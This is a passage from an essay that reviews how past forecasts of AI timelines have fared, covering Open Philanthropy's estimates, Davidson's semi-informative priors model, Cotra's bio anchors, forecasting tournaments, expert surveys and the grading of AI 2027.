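The 10% figure came mostly from conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were friends of Karnofsky's and early-career AI researchers. With three other researchers, they worked on a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI could not yet reproduce. It wasn't clear that the list was long or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error, and many of them might share solutions. Together, the group's estimates suggested a chance of 10% or more.

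Progress in deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, made it more plausible that a few general methods could achieve a lot. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough for transformative AI.

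Karnofsky gave less weight to surveys and computing trends. In the survey he considered most useful, the median answer for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024, but he suspected that people were answering off the cuff. He also said what would have lowered his own figure, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems. His procedure was better than asking famous researchers for a date. But outsiders couldn't check it, because most of the conversations were undocumented, and he didn't expect them to find the post highly convincing.

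Karnofsky also thought there was a "substantial chance" that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts, whereas Muehlhauser thought that more than 40 hours of serious study would probably have prevented this. Both can be right, since a 30% chance of being fooled is substantial even though it is less likely than not. But Karnofsky had spent a fair amount of time on the question over the previous year, so by Muehlhauser's standard he should have been fairly safe. Karnofsky's caution seems better founded, because his method relied on long discussions with a few talented researchers who were excited about their field, which is close to the situation in which Muehlhauser thought he might have been misled. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers weren't representative, and he accepted the risk of looking misguided later because Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that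 would probably fail but might matter enormously.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, later criticised Open Philanthropy from the opposite direction, for expecting AI too late. He didn't think its conceding a 10% chance by 2036 excused this, and compared it to an expert calmly telling passengers on a sinking ship that it had a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week. One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that Open Philanthropy's median around 2020 was roughly 30 years away, but said it had also seen a non-trivial chance of AGI within two decades and had put a lot of effort into that possibility when most people thought AGI was far off. This is a good defence of acting on a 10% chance, but a weaker defence of the 30-year median.

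### Muehlhauser's own forecasts

On his timelines page in October 2015, Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of about 10 to 120 years for the arrival of HLMI, or about 2025 to 2135. He called this estimate unstable and said that if he forgot it and someone asked him again, he might well answer 15 to 90 years. He also predicted "confidently" that there would be no HLMI within ten years, partly by thinking about what AI systems still lacked and guessing the shortest path to it. The two forecasts fit together a little awkwardly, because if he split the remaining 30% evenly between the two ends, he was giving HLMI a 15% chance of arriving before late 2025.

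The ten-year prediction was right, since no AI system in October 2025 could match the median worker in 95% of occupations. Wiblin (2026) describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* how even the systems of mid-2026 fell short of this. They often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, but still struggled with messier work such as running a shop. Success rates can also hide large gaps in what an AI can do. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that a 50% success rate typically means an AI always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

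The 70% interval is harder to judge. Its early end has passed, so it can now be wrong only if HLMI arrives after 2135, more than a century from now. An interval that wide is unlikely to be wrong, but it is of limited use for planning. AI already does day-long software tasks and makes breakthroughs in mathematics, so a date near the early end looks much more likely than one near 2135.

### Davidson's model of the years of failure

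Muehlhauser's review is about failed predictions, but the fact that nobody has built AGI might itself be a reason to expect a long wait, whatever anyone predicted. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used this idea to estimate the probability of AGI by 2036, a year he chose so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

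The simplest version treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession assumes complete ignorance about this chance at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success, as if one success and one failure had occurred before the first trial. After the 64 years of failure up to 2020, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the next 16 years together. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

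Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a smaller first-trial chance, 1/*N*. He mostly kept the one imaginary success, which he calls a "virtual success", so there are now *N* − 1 imaginary failures. After *n* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

To get this, multiply together the chances of failing in each of the *m* trials. Almost everything cancels, leaving (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and the chance of success is one minus this. The formula shows how much the 64 years of failure should change a person's mind:

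| First-trial chance | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years of the field | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years without AGI should greatly lower the forecast of someone who started out very optimistic, but should change little for someone who started at 1/300, and so thought AGI had only an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Davidson concludes that the failure to develop AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his model, a forecast much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

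Davidson's best guess for the first-trial chance was about 1/300, which he reached by comparing AGI with other achievements. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build, where his 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often new technologies transform work and society, and how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. He thought all of these arguments fairly weak, and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide to the model, gives his first-trial chance as 4%, but this is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

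The 4% counts every year equally, although far more effort goes into AI now than in 1960. Davidson corrected for this in two ways:

- **Researchers.** Here a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so one year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past years become about 160 and the next 16 become about 40, and the formula gives 40/499, or 8%.
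- **Computing power.** Here a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This was growing so quickly that Davidson's estimate rose to 15%, or 13% once he allowed for fewer virtual successes.

The average of 4%, 8% and 13% is just over 8%. In his more elaborate final calculation, Davidson gives each of the three definitions of a trial a starting weight of 30%, leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then reduces the weight of whichever versions gave AGI by 2020 the highest probability. The result is also about 8%, and other inputs that he finds plausible give between 1% and 18%.

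The model leaves out, by design, how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson acknowledges that this made its near-term probabilities too high in 2021, because the systems of the time were still far from AGI. In late 2026 it probably makes them too low. The 8% was a reasonable starting point only for someone who knew nothing about the state of AI.

### Cotra's model

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, which Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020, relied on the kind of evidence that Muehlhauser trusted least on the 2016 timelines page. He gave very little weight to forecasts based on trends in computing power, partly because better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then worked out when someone would be able to afford it. Her median estimate was in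 the early 2050s.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers the approach largely sound but the date about twenty years too late, judging by current forecasts. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Her main source implied about 68%. She lowered it to avoid over-optimism, because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on narrow, well-measured tasks, and this made the forecast worse. John Crox later put newer data into Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030.

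Cotra has since made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her January forecasts for AI's software engineering abilities in 2026 already felt "much too conservative", with about ten months of the year left.

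## How later AI forecasts have fared when scored

The forecasts in the 2016 review were too vague and too few to score properly. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence outside AI in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He searched for existing studies of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one.

Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from any of these forecasting exercises. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would fulfill a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. As with the early AI forecasts, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no baseline, such as a simple continuation of the trend, to show whether the questions were hard. Forecasters also had little reason to try to be accurate, since, as far as Muehlhauser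 could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever checked the results.

Most of the recent AI forecasts avoid at least the first two problems, because they give numerical answers to fairly precise questions. But the ones whose target dates have passed were made no more than about six years ahead, so none is long-range in Muehlhauser's sense.

### The 2016 survey and the Metaculus tournament

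In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) judged that 10 of the tasks had been achieved on time, compared with about 9 implied by the median answers. The experts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.19. Zero would be perfect, and answering 50% every time would give 0.25. If every estimate had been 1.5 times longer or shorter, the score would have worsened to about 0.27. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also judged the experts' overall pace on these tasks "just right".

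The experts forecast the overall pace well, but their forecasts for individual tasks were less impressive. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21. The experts did only slightly better, though Levermore's method rounded their probabilities down, which counts against them. AI progressed faster than they expected in coding and text generation, and slower in robotics and game playing.

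In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament with prize money on the website Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts on the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias. The combined forecasts were only narrowly better than chance. Some of the overestimates may not matter much, because one of the computing questions was about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

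### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament missed by much more. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

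Four of these questions were about AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. For the result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, superforecasters had given 7.2% and experts 25%.

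These four misses shouldn't count as independent evidence, because anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong. Together they are still a large error for forecasters whose main qualification is accuracy.

Forecasters in the same tournament were far too optimistic about green technology, so their error on AI didn't come from a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people expect more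 from the field they work in, as Karnofsky suspected of AI researchers. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The tournament also included the baselines that Muehlhauser had found missing from older studies. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extrapolated the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

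### Forecasts for 2025

The record looks better among people who already expected fast progress. For a survey by the AI Digest website, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had come through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
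| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on SWE-bench and FrontierMath to about 72% and 24% while the survey was still open, so some respondents had newer scores to work from than others. The forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected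 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared forecasts from a wider range of people in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same people repeatedly.

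| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | AI reached this in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
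| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the panel were higher than most, but several were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming that progress would fall between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on such a trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%.

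The comparison is informal, and its timing biases it towards finding that forecasts were too low. If AI had already passed an end-of-2026 forecast by October, that forecast was certainly too low, but no forecast for that date could yet be shown to be too high. Forecasts of HLMI dates have the opposite problem, since only the early ones can be shown to be wrong. The bias can't explain misses as large as these, though, and it doesn't apply to the forecasts for the end of 2025, which had already passed.

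The largest miss was on the mathematics question. The survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median answer of about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. A median of 2054 doesn't rule out an early success, but assuming the same chance every year, it implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd had given a similar event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast came true, but it gave little indication of how soon the solution would come.

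Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much too soon. Todd suggests that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders predicted within six would have done pretty well. A delay of up to a year is small compared with a miss of 28 years, but it means some predictions took up to three times as long as the leaders said. It would be risky to apply the same rule to their predictions about AGI, which they expect to take years.

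### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was bolder than almost every other forecast and has still turned out to be fairly close. It described month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so even if their probabilities were right, events would probably run behind the scenario.

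The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, something the scenario expected after 13 months would take 20. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The estimate would be 75% with a plain average of the individual predictions, but nearly half of these were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead. They were grading their own work, although they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet.

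By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, with a central figure of about 75%. In November, one important measure moved ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is rough, however. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2.

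Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and then earlier again. One of his milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. He was responding to evidence, but the date moved by two years in eight months, which makes it too unstable to plan around closely.

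The scenario did much worse on politics. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into systems that reason in notes to themselves and then into agents, but he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that forecasters can extend a graph of AI capabilities but have no such graph for how governments and voters will respond. The public's limited concern about AI in 2025 fits this explanation. The surprise over revenue doesn't, because forecasters expected too little revenue even though it had a clear trend.

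### Survey medians for HLMI

AI researchers' dates for HLMI itself have moved earlier too. The surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 define HLMI strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues trace the medians:

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

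Levermore gives the 2016 median as 2056, or 40 years away. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Their results could differ partly by chance because they had different respondents, but the 2023 survey was large, with 2,778 respondents according to AI Impacts, and its questions were mostly identical to those of 2022.

The dates themselves are fragile. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years after HLMI. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time needed for economic deployment, but both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible and to ignore adoption. Wording matters in other ways as well. In 2016, people who named a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within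 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%. The medians also depend on how researchers turn each person's few answers into a full curve and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

These surveys never showed the habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead that Armstrong and Sotala found in their collection of individual predictions. The median was 40 to 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022, and it came within 25 years only in 2023. Sarma and colleagues ask whether progress has broken the habit or "merely shifted it", because the latest median, 2047, was still roughly two decades away. If researchers always named a date two decades off, the date would move later every year, but the median moved 14 years earlier in seven years. It seems more likely that they were reacting to what AI could do,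 though they may have reacted too late or too strongly.

Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal because surveys, prediction platforms and computing models all show it, but they have little confidence in any specific year. The agreement between these methods is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since the people behind them saw the same AI systems improve and often read one another's work, and so could all be making the same mistake.

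### Why benchmark scores don't settle HLMI dates

There is little evidence for trusting the HLMI dates of whoever did best on recent questions. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

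One reason is that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards HLMI. RE-Bench uses self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. So an AI could exceed the human score on RE-Bench and still be unable to do that research.

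It is also hard to measure how far AI systems still are from AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Scores on the first 80% can't settle which is true. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks should still expect faster progress on the next ones, and should move their HLMI date earlier if they based it on those low expectations. But if they based it on doubts about robotics or about learning on the job, benchmark results in mathematics give them much less reason to change it.

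Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer periods either. Most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, covered only the next one to six months. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.
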